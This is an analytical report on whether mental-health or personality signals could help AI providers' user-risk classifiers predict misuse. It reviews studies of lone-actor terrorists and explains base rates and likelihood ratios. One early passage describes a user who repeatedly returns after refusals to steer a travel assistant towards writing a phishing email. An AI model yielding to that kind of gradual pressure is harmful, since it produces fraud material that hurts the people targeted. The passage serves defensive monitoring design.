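# Does mental-health or personality profiling predict AI misuse by individuals? What the evidence on lone attackers means for user-risk classifiers

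## What is a user-risk classifier, and what could it know about a person?

A lone actor, popularly called a "lone wolf", is a person who plans and carries out an attack alone. Lone actors have a recorded mental illness more often than members of terrorist groups do, but a diagnosis is a poor guide to who will attack, because almost no one who has one ever attacks anybody. Police forces and psychiatrists have dealt with this problem for years. Companies that run AI chatbots now face it too, because they have begun to score users on how dangerous they might be, and people type a great deal about their state of mind into chatbots. The question is whether a company should use any of that material to judge who is likely to do harm.

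A user-risk classifier is a system that scores an account or a person, and not only a single message, for likely misuse. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, often by giving each one a number and acting when the number passes a threshold. Real systems use more than one program. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mentions classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained staff at OpenAI then review what the software flags.

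### Messages, conduct and traits

The simplest approach is to score each message. OpenAI (2025) described classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. In its developer documentation, OpenAI explains that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk level and can currently block someone for suspicious biology or chemistry requests. A request for a nerve gas recipe would score high whoever sent it, so the classifier needs no information about the sender.

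A classifier that scores an account's conduct over time needs more than single messages, because the evidence lies in their sequence. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), a paper on the security of software built on language models, gives the example of a user who asks a company's travel assistant for a hypothetical phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords, and says it is for security testing. The assistant refuses, but the user keeps coming back and gradually steers it towards the malicious text. A curious employee might make one such request, but repeated attempts after several refusals are harder to excuse. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds that the pattern can stretch across separate chats, since a hint of harmful intent in one can change the meaning of an ordinary-looking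 request in the next. To track this, OpenAI uses a "safety summary", a short factual note on the earlier chat that a model writes and the company keeps for a limited time.

A provider can also score what a person is like, and the clearest working example is age. OpenAI estimates from behaviour and other signals whether a user is under 18. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers even where nothing suggests violent intent. The psychological equivalent would be a system that read someone's chats, inferred paranoia or a high score for narcissism, and then sent that person's questions about explosives to a reviewer sooner than other users' questions. An adult whom OpenAI wrongly classes as a teenager can prove their age through an outside verification company, but a person wrongly classed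 as paranoid has no document that would prove otherwise.

A trait signal is information about what a person is like, such as their age, a diagnosis, a symptom or a personality score for narcissism. A conduct signal is information about what a person has done or said, such as a threat, a request for help planning an attack or a return after a ban. Conduct signals also include leakage, which is telling a third party, in any form, of an intention to do harm. A user who describes a plan to do harm to a chatbot is doing something close to leakage.

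Both kinds of signal reach the company through the same text, so they are easy to confuse. "I have bipolar disorder" is a trait signal, while "I am going to hurt my brother on Friday" is a conduct signal, whatever the speaker's health. Some descriptions mix the two. OpenAI's account of its safety summaries refers to "earlier signs of distress or possible harmful intent", although many people are in distress and few of them intend to harm anyone else. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT will answer more conservatively after "warning signs" of violence in recent chats, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company has not defined the phrase. The system relies on conduct if the warning signs are threats and requests for tactics, but it also relies on traits if they include despair or odd beliefs.

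### What a provider can see

A chatbot company has a user's text, uploaded files and a record of how the account behaves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds signals borrowed from banking, such as a jump in usage above the expected volume or a change in who owns the account, and suggests that developers could check the identity of people who want access to models with dangerous uses. The company ordinarily has no medical records, interviews or contact with relatives, which limits what it can know about mental health in particular. A mental disorder is a diagnosed condition, while mental health difficulty is a much wider category that includes diagnosed disorders, suspected disorders and psychological problems generally. At best, the company sees a user's statement that a doctor once made a diagnosis, so in practice it could detect only the wider category, which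 includes an enormous number of people.

An account may also cover many people, or only part of what one person does. Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products, so OpenAI receives their requests from a business. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that the business attach a "safety identifier", a scrambled code that stays the same for each end user. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, without these identifiers, suspicious activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily, including users who did nothing suspicious. One person may also spread their work over several services. In a threat report of February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's AI model, so no single provider held the full record of that person's conduct.

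### From a cautious answer to the police

A score matters because of what follows from it. The possible actions form a ladder, from mildest to gravest:

1. A more cautious answer. The chatbot leaves out a detail, tries to calm the user or points to a source of help. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes interventions of this kind, which interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. A slightly firmer version is to end the chat, which ChatGPT will be able to do when a user seems fixated on violence.
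2. Human review. An employee reads the flagged conversation and what surrounds it. The user loses some privacy and may never find out.
3. Suspension. The account stops working for a time. OpenAI does this with its cybersecurity models while it looks into suspicious activity, and it concedes that its checks may catch legitimate security research.
4. A ban. OpenAI also tries to close the user's other accounts and to stop new ones. Where it blocks a single end user of another company's product, it says that it currently has no way to unblock that identifier.
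5. A police referral, which is a company's decision to pass a user's identity and conversations to law enforcement. OpenAI reserves it for an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

Companies do not have to escalate one step at a time. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which governs the chatbot Claude, lets the company warn or throttle a user it suspects of a violation, or suspend or terminate their access. Reporting a user to the police differs from these steps because the company loses control of what happens next. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, a Florida woman faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported her chat with Claude. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, a farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody after a referral by OpenAI; he denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators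 received his side of the conversation without ChatGPT's replies.

The most careful human review resembles threat assessment, in which someone, usually with training, judges whether a particular person is moving towards violence. OpenAI uses structured criteria to investigate its most serious cases and consults mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. An expert who weighs one person's symptoms alongside that person's threats uses psychological information quite differently from software that searches millions of accounts for symptoms.

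### Misuse is several different things

In this report, AI misuse means a person's use of an AI system to cause or prepare harm to others. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* uses a broader definition that counts any use that violates a system's intended purpose, its policies or the law, which would include many violations that harm no one. The narrower definition also excludes people who are a danger only to themselves. This exclusion matters because OpenAI's safety summaries cover suicide and self-harm together with harm to others, and signs of suffering detected in order to help someone could easily be used as evidence that the person is dangerous.

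Within the narrow definition, the main kinds of misuse are violence, fraud, computer intrusion, sexual imagery of children and covert influence operations, in which someone hides who is behind a political message. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the following three months, it made a little over 200 police referrals about possible violence. The periods and reporting thresholds differ, so the exact ratio means little, but there were several hundred times as many NCMEC reports as police referrals. For scams, hacking and influence operations, the available count is of networks, each of which can run many accounts. Nimmo (2025), reporting for OpenAI, put the number of networks disrupted since February 2024 at more than 40.

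The total number of bans is not much help in measuring misuse either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, but according to its support pages, the company also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service and for signing up from an unsupported country.

The perpetrators differ as much as the frequencies do. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. It operated as a business, with advertising copy and a sales process, and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Evidence about lone actors concerns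 violence by individuals, and there is little reason to expect a history of depression to identify the staff of a propaganda office. The user's psychology is also barely relevant to detecting much abusive imagery. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the same half-year, 12,614 came from hash-matching, which recognises the file without using any information about the person who uploaded it.

### How to judge a test

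To judge any classifier, we need a few terms from medicine. Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 10 of them have. The base rate, the share of a population that has the outcome, is 1 per cent. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning it flags 90 per cent of the people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning it gives a negative result to 90 per cent of the people who don't.

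| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags them | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Test leaves them alone | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 people with a positive result, 9 are ill, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are cases, is about 8 per cent. Most people guess near 90 per cent. The value is low even though the test is not bad, because there are so many healthy people that a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than true ones.

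The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a signal is among cases than among non-cases. Here 90 per cent of the ill test positive and 10 per cent of the healthy do, so the ratio is 9. It shows how far a positive result should move an estimate. Before the test, the odds of illness were 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is the same 8 per cent. If the same test is given to 1,000 patients of whom 200 are ill, it flags 180 of the ill and 80 of the healthy, and the positive predictive value rises to 69 per cent even though the test has not changed.

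Studies of offenders often report an odds ratio instead, which is the odds of having a trait in one group divided by the odds in another. An odds ratio can make a test or trait look much more informative than it is. In the example, the odds of a positive result are 9 to 1 among the ill and 1 to 9 among the healthy, so the odds ratio is 81, although the test's likelihood ratio is only 9. The odds ratio also depends on the comparison group. If 30 in 100 patients on a ward smoke, the odds ratio for smoking is about 8 compared with a gym where 5 in 100 members smoke, and exactly 1 compared with a bar where 30 in 100 of the staff do. Similarly, comparing lone actors with members of terrorist groups could inflate the odds ratio for mental illness, because a group may turn away recruits who seem unstable.

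AI companies do not publish enough figures to fill in a table like the one above. Rijo notes that OpenAI reported its 200-odd referrals without saying how many users or conversations were behind them, or how many led to charges. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans out of 398,000 appeals, a little over a tenth, but that rate covers only people who appealed and can't be used to assess misusers the company never flagged.

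### Three claims that are easy to run together

Arguments about mental illness and dangerous users tend to confuse three claims: that a trait is more common among offenders, that it predicts offending, and that acting on it does more good than harm. A medical example shows how these differ. Tiredness is more common among people with thyroid disease, but a doctor who diagnosed the disease from tiredness alone would be wrong most of the time. Even a very accurate test might be a mistake to use if the treatment did more damage than the disease.

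A study that compares offenders with a suitable group of other people can support the claim that a trait is more common among offenders. Showing that the trait predicts misuse is harder, because it requires a test on the population where the classifier will run, at that population's base rate. The trait must also add information to the conduct signals the provider already has. If a user has asked how to get a rifle past a school's metal detectors, knowing that the user is also depressed may barely change the risk estimate.

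Whether acting on the trait does more good than harm depends on how severe the response is. If a user-risk classifier did as well as the medical test, one in every twelve people it flagged would be a true case. Giving the eleven harmless people a vaguer answer about explosives than they wanted would annoy them, but sending police to their doors because of the same score would be far more serious.

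## How common is mental illness among lone attackers?

Researchers have found mental health difficulties in a fifth to more than half of lone actors, depending on what they count as illness and where they look for it. Nearly all of this research is about terrorism, so it mostly leaves out people who attack alone over a purely personal grievance.

### How opinion changed

Silke's 2024 editorial, *Make out that the fellow is insane*, traces the idea that terrorists are mad back two thousand years to the historian Josephus. In the 1970s and 1980s, some academics argued that an underlying disorder, often a personality disorder, drove some terrorists to violence.

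Studies of organised groups did not support this theory. Lyons and Harbinson assessed 47 people charged with murder over paramilitary killings in Northern Ireland between 1974 and 1984, and concluded that they were less likely than non-political offenders to have a mental disorder and more likely to come from a stable family. Marc Sageman studied 172 members of al-Qaeda's networks and found two with psychotic disorders, about as many as one would expect among any 172 people. He concluded that terrorism was a group phenomenon and that searching for individual characteristics was a dead end. Many researchers came to believe that members of the Provisional IRA or the Basque separatist group ETA had much the same mental health as everyone else. According to *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022), the field eventually dropped the theory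 as "unfair" to the terrorist.

But these studies provided very little evidence about lone actors, because a sample of terrorists in general would contain hardly any of them. *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, cites Ramón Spaaij's count of terrorist incidents in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010, in which lone actors carried out only 1.8 per cent of the attacks. Researchers returned to the question of mental illness when they began to study lone actors separately.

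### Lone actors compared with group members

*Terrorism and Psychopathology*, a set of lecture slides by Corner, lists two early comparisons from the United States. Hewitt (2003) found a mental disorder in 22 per cent of terrorists who acted alone and 8.1 per cent of those in groups, across a range of ideologies. Gruenewald, Chermak and Freilich (2013) studied fatal far-right attacks between 1990 and 2010, using a database built from public records such as press reports and court papers. They found a reported history of mental illness in 40.4 per cent of 47 lone actors (19 people) and 7.6 per cent of 92 group members (7 people).

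The best-known figure comes from *A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2014), which compared 119 lone actors from the United States and Europe with a matched sample of group members and found that the odds of mental illness were 13.49 times higher among the lone actors. People often repeat this as "13.5 times more likely", as Corner's own slides do, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. Silke reports the underlying rates as 31.9 per cent for lone actors and 3.4 per cent for group members, so lone actors were about nine times as likely to have a recorded illness.

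The ratio also depends on very few people. Silke gives the size of the group sample as 428, but Sarma and colleagues list it as 119. The smaller figure is more likely to be right, because 38 ill lone actors out of 119 and 4 ill group members out of 119 give the odds ratio of 13.49. If the records had mentioned illness in four more group members, the ratio would have been about 6.5.

In a later study with Oliver Mason, Corner and Gill separated lone actors from "solo actors", who also attack alone but with training, equipment or direction from a group. About 40 per cent of the lone actors had a mental disorder, compared with about 20 per cent of the solo actors, just over 5 per cent of people who attacked in pairs and less than 3 per cent of group members. Illness appears to become rarer as more people are involved.

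A British study with better data supports the difference between lone and group actors but not the gradient. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) used specialists' risk assessment reports on convicted extremists. It covered 143 attackers sentenced between 1983 and 2021, of whom 44 acted alone, 20 in pairs and 79 in groups. Jacques (2024), in *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study*, quotes the rates as 57 per cent for lone actors, 45 per cent for pairs and 10 per cent for group actors. The rate for pairs was close to the rate for lone actors, although it represents only nine people.

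The researchers also counted neurodivergence (which includes autism) and personality disorder in the 57 per cent, so it is not a rate of mental illness in the ordinary sense. The sample contains only people whom a court had sentenced, so it leaves out attackers who died.

| Study | Lone actors | Group members | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt | 22% | 8.1% | 3.2 |
| Gruenewald, Chermak and Freilich | 40.4% | 7.6% | 8.2 |
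| Corner and Gill | 31.9% | 3.4% | 13.5 |
| Kenyon and colleagues | 57% | 10% | about 12 |

Only the third odds ratio was published; the others are calculated from the percentages. The British result matters most because it avoids a reporting bias that could affect the American ones. Journalists write more about people who attack alone than about minor members of a cell, so a database built from newspapers would show more illness among lone actors even if there were no real difference. In the British study, specialists had written the same kind of report on everyone, and lone actors still had higher rates of illness. In a French study, Monod and colleagues assessed 90 people detained for jihadist terrorism. They found an active psychiatric illness in 30 per cent, and illness was again associated with acting alone.

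The specialists' overall risk assessments did not differ between the British groups, even though the groups' mental health differed so much. The advice in Nottingham Trent University's (2024) announcement of the results was to pay particular attention to people with mental health concerns who also express support for extreme views. That advice combines a trait signal with a conduct signal.

### The Campbell review

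The most complete count is a systematic review by Sarma and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration. They found 56 papers covering 73 samples of terrorists, 13,648 people in all. They pooled the samples that did not overlap, grouping them by how strictly each study defined a mental health difficulty. The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each pooled rate is.

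| What the studies counted over a lifetime | Samples | Pooled rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed mental disorder | 18 | 17.4% | 11.1–26.3% |
| Suspected disorder | 8 | 23.2% | 13.8–36.4% |
| Psychological problems | 21 | 28.5% | 21.0–37.5% |
| Any of these | 37 | 25.5% | 20.2–31.6% |
| Any of these, lone actors only | 14 | 36.1% | 29.1–43.7% |
| Any of these, all other terrorists | 23 | 20.5% | 15.0–27.5% |

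The samples behind these averages had rates of diagnosed disorder ranging from 0.5 per cent to 42.4 per cent. The reviewers estimated that about 95 per cent of this variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

Sarma and colleagues used a worldwide estimate as their benchmark for the public: 29.2 per cent of people have a mental disorder at some point in their lives. The rate among terrorists as a whole is well below that. The reviewers concluded that the evidence does not support the belief that terrorists have more mental health difficulties than other people.

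Lone actors have a higher rate of mental-health problems than other terrorists, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds ratio is about 2.2, a smaller gap than in studies that compared the two groups directly, partly because some of the "other" samples include lone actors. It is much less clear whether lone actors have a higher rate than the public. Their 36.1 per cent includes suspected disorders and less strictly defined psychological problems, while the public's 29.2 per cent counts only disorders confirmed by a structured psychiatric interview. In a British study that followed people born in 1958 and used a wider measure, 50.7 per cent had been in psychological distress at some time, so the lone actors' rate does not look high by comparison.

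I would not read the comparison as reassuring either, because problems with the benchmark bias it the other way, making mental illness look relatively less common among the terrorists. The surveys behind the benchmark interviewed every participant, so they picked up illnesses that would never reach a newspaper or a court. They also covered ages 16 to 65, while the terrorists were about 90 per cent male and on average about 28 years old, and someone aged 28 has had less time to be diagnosed than someone aged 60. According to the review, a fair test needs a population matched for age and sex, which it did not have.

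Nine of the papers compared terrorists directly with other people, nearly always other serious offenders. For lifetime difficulties, the five odds ratios ranged from 0.68 to 3.13, and the reviewers did not average them because the comparison groups differed so much. Four of the five fell between 0.68 and 0.73, too close to 1 to show a difference in samples of that size. In one of these four, Horgan and colleagues compared 71 lone-actor terrorists with 115 people who had committed mass murder alone. The lone terrorists were no more likely to be ill than the other lone killers, so their illness may have more to do with acting alone than with terrorism.

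The odds ratio of 3.13 comes from Liem and colleagues, who compared 98 European lone actors with 300 ordinary homicide offenders. Thirty-six of the lone actors showed some indication of mental illness, as did 47 of the homicide offenders. The ratio is fragile because information was missing for 202 of the homicide offenders, and the calculation counts them all as healthy. Among the 98 homicide offenders whose mental health was known, 48 per cent showed some indication of mental illness, compared with 37 per cent of the lone actors. Leaving out the missing cases lowers the odds ratio to about 0.63.

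Only one study, by Dhumad and colleagues in Iraq, used a comparison group from the general community. Compared with this group, the 160 convicted terrorists had about twice the odds of childhood conduct disorder, a pattern of serious rule-breaking and aggression. They had lower odds of antisocial personality disorder than a group of convicted murderers.

The reviewers rated this research as poor quality. In their abstract they rated every study at high risk of bias, although in their detailed ratings one of the 51 prevalence papers passed. The standard was strict, since one failed item was enough for a high-risk rating. Some of the papers had also recorded mental health only in passing. Still, common failings such as unreported missing data could easily change the results.

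### Why the results conflict

Missing data can change a rate more than any real difference between groups. LaFree and colleagues studied 1,473 American extremists through public records and found information about mental health for only 284, of whom 43 per cent had a mental illness. If the other 1,189 are all counted as healthy, the rate drops to 8.4 per cent. Silke cites the lower figure as evidence that terrorists are healthier than the average American, but that conclusion requires assuming that people with no mental health information in their records were healthy. The 43 per cent figure is no more reliable, because reporters and courts are more likely to mention mental health when something is wrong.

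Public sources seem to miss many mental-health difficulties. In the Campbell review, studies based on interviews or restricted official files found a difficulty in 39.1 per cent of terrorists, against 21.2 per cent in studies based on public sources. Journalists can also overstate mental illness. After a man stabbed two counter-terrorism officers in Melbourne in 2014, reports mentioned that his family had urged him to see a counsellor about erratic behaviour, but the family was probably worried about his growing extremism.

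How a study defines mental illness matters about as much. Weenink found a diagnosed disorder in 6 per cent of 140 Dutch people on a police list of actual and would-be jihadist travellers to Syria. In a later study of 319 people on an updated list, including 108 from the first study, the rate rose to 28 per cent, mainly because Weenink no longer required a formal diagnosis. In their sample of 119, Corner and Gill also counted some people who had no diagnosis but whose reported symptoms fitted a diagnostic manual, so Sarma and colleagues classed the result as suspected disorder.

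Researchers don't agree on who counts as a lone actor either. Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder reviewed 109 sources and found no accepted definition. Some researchers allow one or two accomplices, and some allow direction from a group. Of the 119 "lone actors" in Corner and Gill's sample, 87 had no link to a group's command, 21 had one, and 11 belonged to pairs. If those last two groups really have lower rates of mental illness, including them would have made the gap look smaller than it is.

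Timing is also a problem, because involvement in terrorism can itself make people ill. Corner examined terrorists' autobiographies and found that 23.1 per cent described psychological distress before they joined, but 45.9 per cent described it during their involvement. Of those who had been free of distress beforehand, 65 per cent reported it later, and distress often went with burnout and guilt. The Campbell review found a pooled rate of 27.8 per cent across studies of difficulties that came first. In most of those studies, though, "first" meant before the arrest or attack, which could be years after the person became involved. Even if illness did come first, that would not prove it was the cause, since isolation or discrimination might lead to both illness and extremism.

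The usual explanation for the gap between lone and group actors is that groups screen out unstable recruits. The Provisional IRA looked for psychologically robust people because it feared others would become informers or talk under police questioning. Corner and Gill's rate of 3.4 per cent for group members is far below any estimate for the general public. This suggests that either the screening was very thorough or the records missed most cases.

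Corner doubts that screening is so thorough. Only 46.2 per cent of the autobiographies mentioned any recruitment process, and writers who had been in distress beforehand did not differ detectably from the rest. One former white supremacist recalled that the group tended to take people who were "51% mentally stable". Bubolz and Simi, who interviewed former members of such groups, suggest that some may prefer recruits with mental health problems. But people a group turned away do not write memoirs about life inside it, so autobiographies are a poor source of evidence about rejection. Screening probably explains part of the gap and varies considerably between groups.

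### Particular diagnoses

The overall rate combines conditions that have little in common. In Corner, Gill and Mason's study of 153 attackers, the most common diagnosis was schizophrenia, at 8.5 per cent, compared with roughly 1 per cent of the public. Autism (3.3 per cent) and delusional disorder (2.0 per cent) were also substantially more common than in the general population, while depression (7.2 per cent), post-traumatic stress disorder (3.3 per cent) and anxiety disorders (1.3 per cent) were less common. A review by Schulten, Doosje, Spaaij and Kamphuis also found raised rates of autism, schizophrenia and delusional disorder among lone actors, though only a minority had these conditions.

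These figures need some caution because the 8.5 per cent represents only 13 people, and court files are more likely to record schizophrenia than a bout of depression ten years earlier. The low rates for common conditions may therefore be partly due to incomplete records. Even so, a few fairly rare disorders seem to be more common among lone attackers than in the general population, while there is little sign of this for depression or anxiety, which are much more common in the population.

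Rates of mental illness among lone actors also vary with the cause they act for. Gill, Horgan and Deckert found a disorder in 52 per cent of those who attacked over a single issue, such as abortion or animal rights, but in only 25 per cent of those inspired by al-Qaeda.

### Personality

There is much less evidence on personality. Spaaij's case studies covered five lone actors, three of whom had a diagnosed personality disorder. In the larger study by Corner, Gill and Mason, 6.5 per cent had a personality disorder of an unspecified type. Neither study provides a personality profile that anyone could look for.

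Gottschalk and Gottschalk gave a standard personality questionnaire, the MMPI-2, to 90 Palestinian and Israeli terrorists and to matched civilians. The terrorists scored higher on several scales, including those for paranoid and psychopathic tendencies. But many of them were in prison, which can affect answers. The researchers also reached the Palestinian prisoners with permission from jailed leaders, who could influence which prisoners took part.

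Merari and colleagues tested jailed Palestinians with interviews, questionnaires and projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets a person's drawings or responses to inkblots. They diagnosed an avoidant or dependent personality in nine of 15 would-be suicide bombers (60 per cent) and two of 12 other terrorists (17 per cent). They found psychopathic tendencies in none of the bombers and three of the others (25 per cent). All of these men had worked with organisations, so the study provides little evidence about lone actors.

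Merari and Ganor later interviewed 39 Palestinian prisoners who had attacked without a group's involvement, a sample closer to the right population. This study and the other testing studies all assessed people after arrest, so none of them shows how attackers would have scored on a personality test before the attack.

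## Why does a higher rate of diagnosis not make a usable predictor?

A chatbot company needs to tell future attackers from everybody else who uses its product. The well-known figures on mental illness are almost useless for that because they compare lone actors with members of terrorist groups. Most of the difference in diagnosis rates disappears when lone actors are compared with the public. Attackers are also so rare that even an excellent test would mostly flag harmless people.

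### How the comparison group makes the headline

*Mental Health Disorders and the Terrorist* (Corner, Gill and Mason, 2016) found that roughly 40 per cent of lone actors had a diagnosis. At 40 per cent, their odds of having one are 40 to 60, or 0.667. If the rate among members of terrorist groups is 5 per cent, which is within the published range, the group members' odds are 5 to 95, or 0.0526, and the odds ratio is 0.667 divided by 0.0526, or about 12.7. When lone actors are compared with the public instead, the odds ratio falls to about 1.6, because the lifetime benchmark that Sarma and colleagues used is about 29 per cent, which gives odds of 29 to 71, or 0.408.

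| Lone actors (40%) compared with | Rate in that group | Odds ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of terrorist groups | 5% | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| The public | 29% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Both rows describe the same lone actors but compare them with different groups. The large odds ratio, 12.7, mostly reflects the unusually low rate of recorded illness in terrorist groups, which CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, links to rigorous selection of recruits. That figure would help an investigator who knew an attack was coming and had to decide whether to look for one person or a cell. A company whose users are the public needs the 1.6, because it compares lone actors with the public.

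Even the 1.6 is uncertain, because the 40 per cent comes from public records and the 29 per cent from interview surveys. In *The Base Rate Study* (2020), Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues tried to make the comparison directly. They gave 2,108 people in Britain, the United States and Western Europe a questionnaire based on a list of supposed warning signs, and compared the answers with records on 125 lone-actor terrorists. In the public sample, 26.2 per cent reported a diagnosed mental disorder. The rate among the lone actors was significantly higher, but this comparison also set self-reports from the public against records on the attackers. The volunteers also came from an online panel that did not represent the population. Clemmow and colleagues concluded that no single factor could easily separate the two groups.

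Better measurement would not make diagnosis a good predictor, because diagnoses are too common. The likelihood ratio is only 40 divided by 29, or about 1.4. Even if careful interviews showed that every lone actor had a disorder, the ratio would rise only to 100 divided by 29, or about 3.4.

### Twenty attackers among 100 million users

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is simplest in odds form:

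odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

With A for "this user will attack" and S for "this user shows the signal", the same rule is

P(A | S) / P(not A | S) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(S | A) / P(S | not A)]

where P(S | A) is the probability of the signal among people who will attack.

If, for illustration, 20 of a chatbot's 100 million users will attack somebody within a year, a given user has a 1 in 5 million chance of being an attacker before any test. Twenty is more than jihadist terrorism alone would produce. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, puts the rate in Western countries at about three new global jihadists per 100 million people a year.

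The company now flags everyone with a diagnosis. It flags 8 of the 20 attackers and 29 million other people, so about 1 flag in 3.6 million is right. The other 12 attackers are among the 71 million users it didn't flag, whose risk is about 1 in 5.9 million. Both groups have a tiny risk, and the difference between them is slight. A team that read 1,000 flagged accounts a day would come across an attacker about once in ten years, compared with about once in fourteen years if it picked accounts at random from all users.

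Even a test with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity, far beyond anything in the research on attackers, would flag nearly all 20 attackers along with 1 per cent of the other 100 million people, or about a million. About 1 flag in 50,000 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the test could raise only about 20 false alarms, which requires a specificity of 99.99998 per cent.

A real classifier from the US National Security Agency had the same problem. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the agency's slides describe a program that used 80 variables about each mobile phone user to look for couriers in Pakistan. Its false alarm rate was as low as 0.18 per cent if the agency accepted missing half of the couriers. That gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 280, about two hundred times that of a diagnosis. With 55 million users on record, the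 program would still have produced about 99,000 false matches. The slides may date from 2011 or 2012, and they do not show what the agency did with the results.

### A commoner outcome rescues only the strong test

Many kinds of AI misuse are far more common than terrorist attacks. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 commits fraud, or 100,000 of the same 100 million users. The 99 per cent test would catch 99,000 of them and wrongly flag 999,000 other people. About 9 per cent of the users it flagged would be fraudsters, which might be good enough for deciding whose account a reviewer reads first.

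A trait with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 for fraud, as weak a predictor as diagnosis is for attacks, would raise the company's estimate of the risk from 0.10 per cent to 0.14 per cent.

| Chance that a user is a true case | Attack | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| After a signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 | 1 in 3.6 million | about 1 in 700 |
| After a positive result on the 99% test | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 11 |

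Rarity and weak signals are therefore separate problems. A strong test predicts attacks poorly because they are so rare, but the same test becomes useful when the outcome is more common. The weak trait is of little use for either outcome. Even if half of all users were fraudsters, finding the trait in a user would raise the estimated probability that they were a fraudster only from 50 to 58 per cent. Fraud is much more common than terrorism, which answers the objection about rarity, but psychological profiling still needs a signal that tells fraudsters from other people.

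### The case of schizophrenia

A rare diagnosis can have a higher likelihood ratio than a common one because fewer members of the public have it. Schizophrenia affects roughly 1 per cent of the public, and Corner and colleagues found it in 8.5 per cent of their 153 attackers. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 8.5, six times that of diagnosis in general, which is the strongest published case for using a psychiatric label.

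If the company flagged every user with schizophrenia, it would flag about a million people. Fewer than two of the 20 attackers would be among them, so about 1 flag in 590,000 would identify an attacker, and the company would miss the other 18. That is much better than flagging every user with a diagnosis, but still far too inaccurate to act on.

The 8.5 per cent figure may also be wrong, since it rests on only 13 cases. The true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 14 per cent, and at 14 per cent about 1 flag in 360,000 would be right. Other samples give lower rates. For example, 2 per cent of Weenink's 140 Dutch jihadist travellers had schizophrenia, which would make the likelihood ratio about 2, although most of them were not lone actors. A systematic review, *Is There a Relationship between Psychotic Disorders and the Radicalization Process?*, found extreme variation in the rates of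 schizophrenia and related disorders across samples of radicalised people, and suggested that inconsistent assessment methods might explain some of it. *Radicalisation in adolescents* describes pooled results for 1,705 radicalised adults, of whom 14.4 per cent had a confirmed diagnosis, and no single diagnosis stood out.

A schizophrenia diagnosis might add little to a prediction even when a person has already made a threat. If the odds that such a person will attack are 1 to 100, a likelihood ratio of 8.5 would raise them to about 1 to 12. But the 8.5 comes from comparing attackers with the whole public. If psychosis is also common among people who make threats and never act on them, the ratio among everyone who makes threats would be smaller, and it could be close to 1. A company would have to measure the ratio in that group before relying on it.

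### Why adding more traits helps less than it seems

Under Bayes' rule, many weak signals can combine into a strong one if they are independent, meaning that one gives no information about another, either among attackers or among other people. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, so ten signals with a ratio of 1.4 each give a combined ratio of about 29.

But the figure of 29 applies only to someone who has all ten traits. A missing trait lowers the estimate. Sixty per cent of attackers and 71 per cent of other people have no diagnosis, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.845. Suppose there were fifty independent traits, each as common among attackers and the public as a diagnosis is. A typical attacker would have 20 of them and lack 30. Multiplying twenty ratios of 1.38 by thirty ratios of 0.845 gives a combined ratio of about 4. Checking all fifty traits would therefore raise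 the estimated risk for a typical attacker from 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 1.25 million.

Depression, unemployment, isolation and poor sleep tend to occur in the same people, so a model that multiplies their ratios as if they were independent counts much of the same information several times. In the extreme case, where everyone with a diagnosis is also isolated and nobody else is, the two traits together have a ratio of 1.4, the same as either one alone, but multiplying their ratios would give 1.9.

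Clemmow and colleagues separated the questions they considered sensitive from the rest and counted how many indicators each person had. These counts show that even a combination of many ordinary traits is of little use for prediction.

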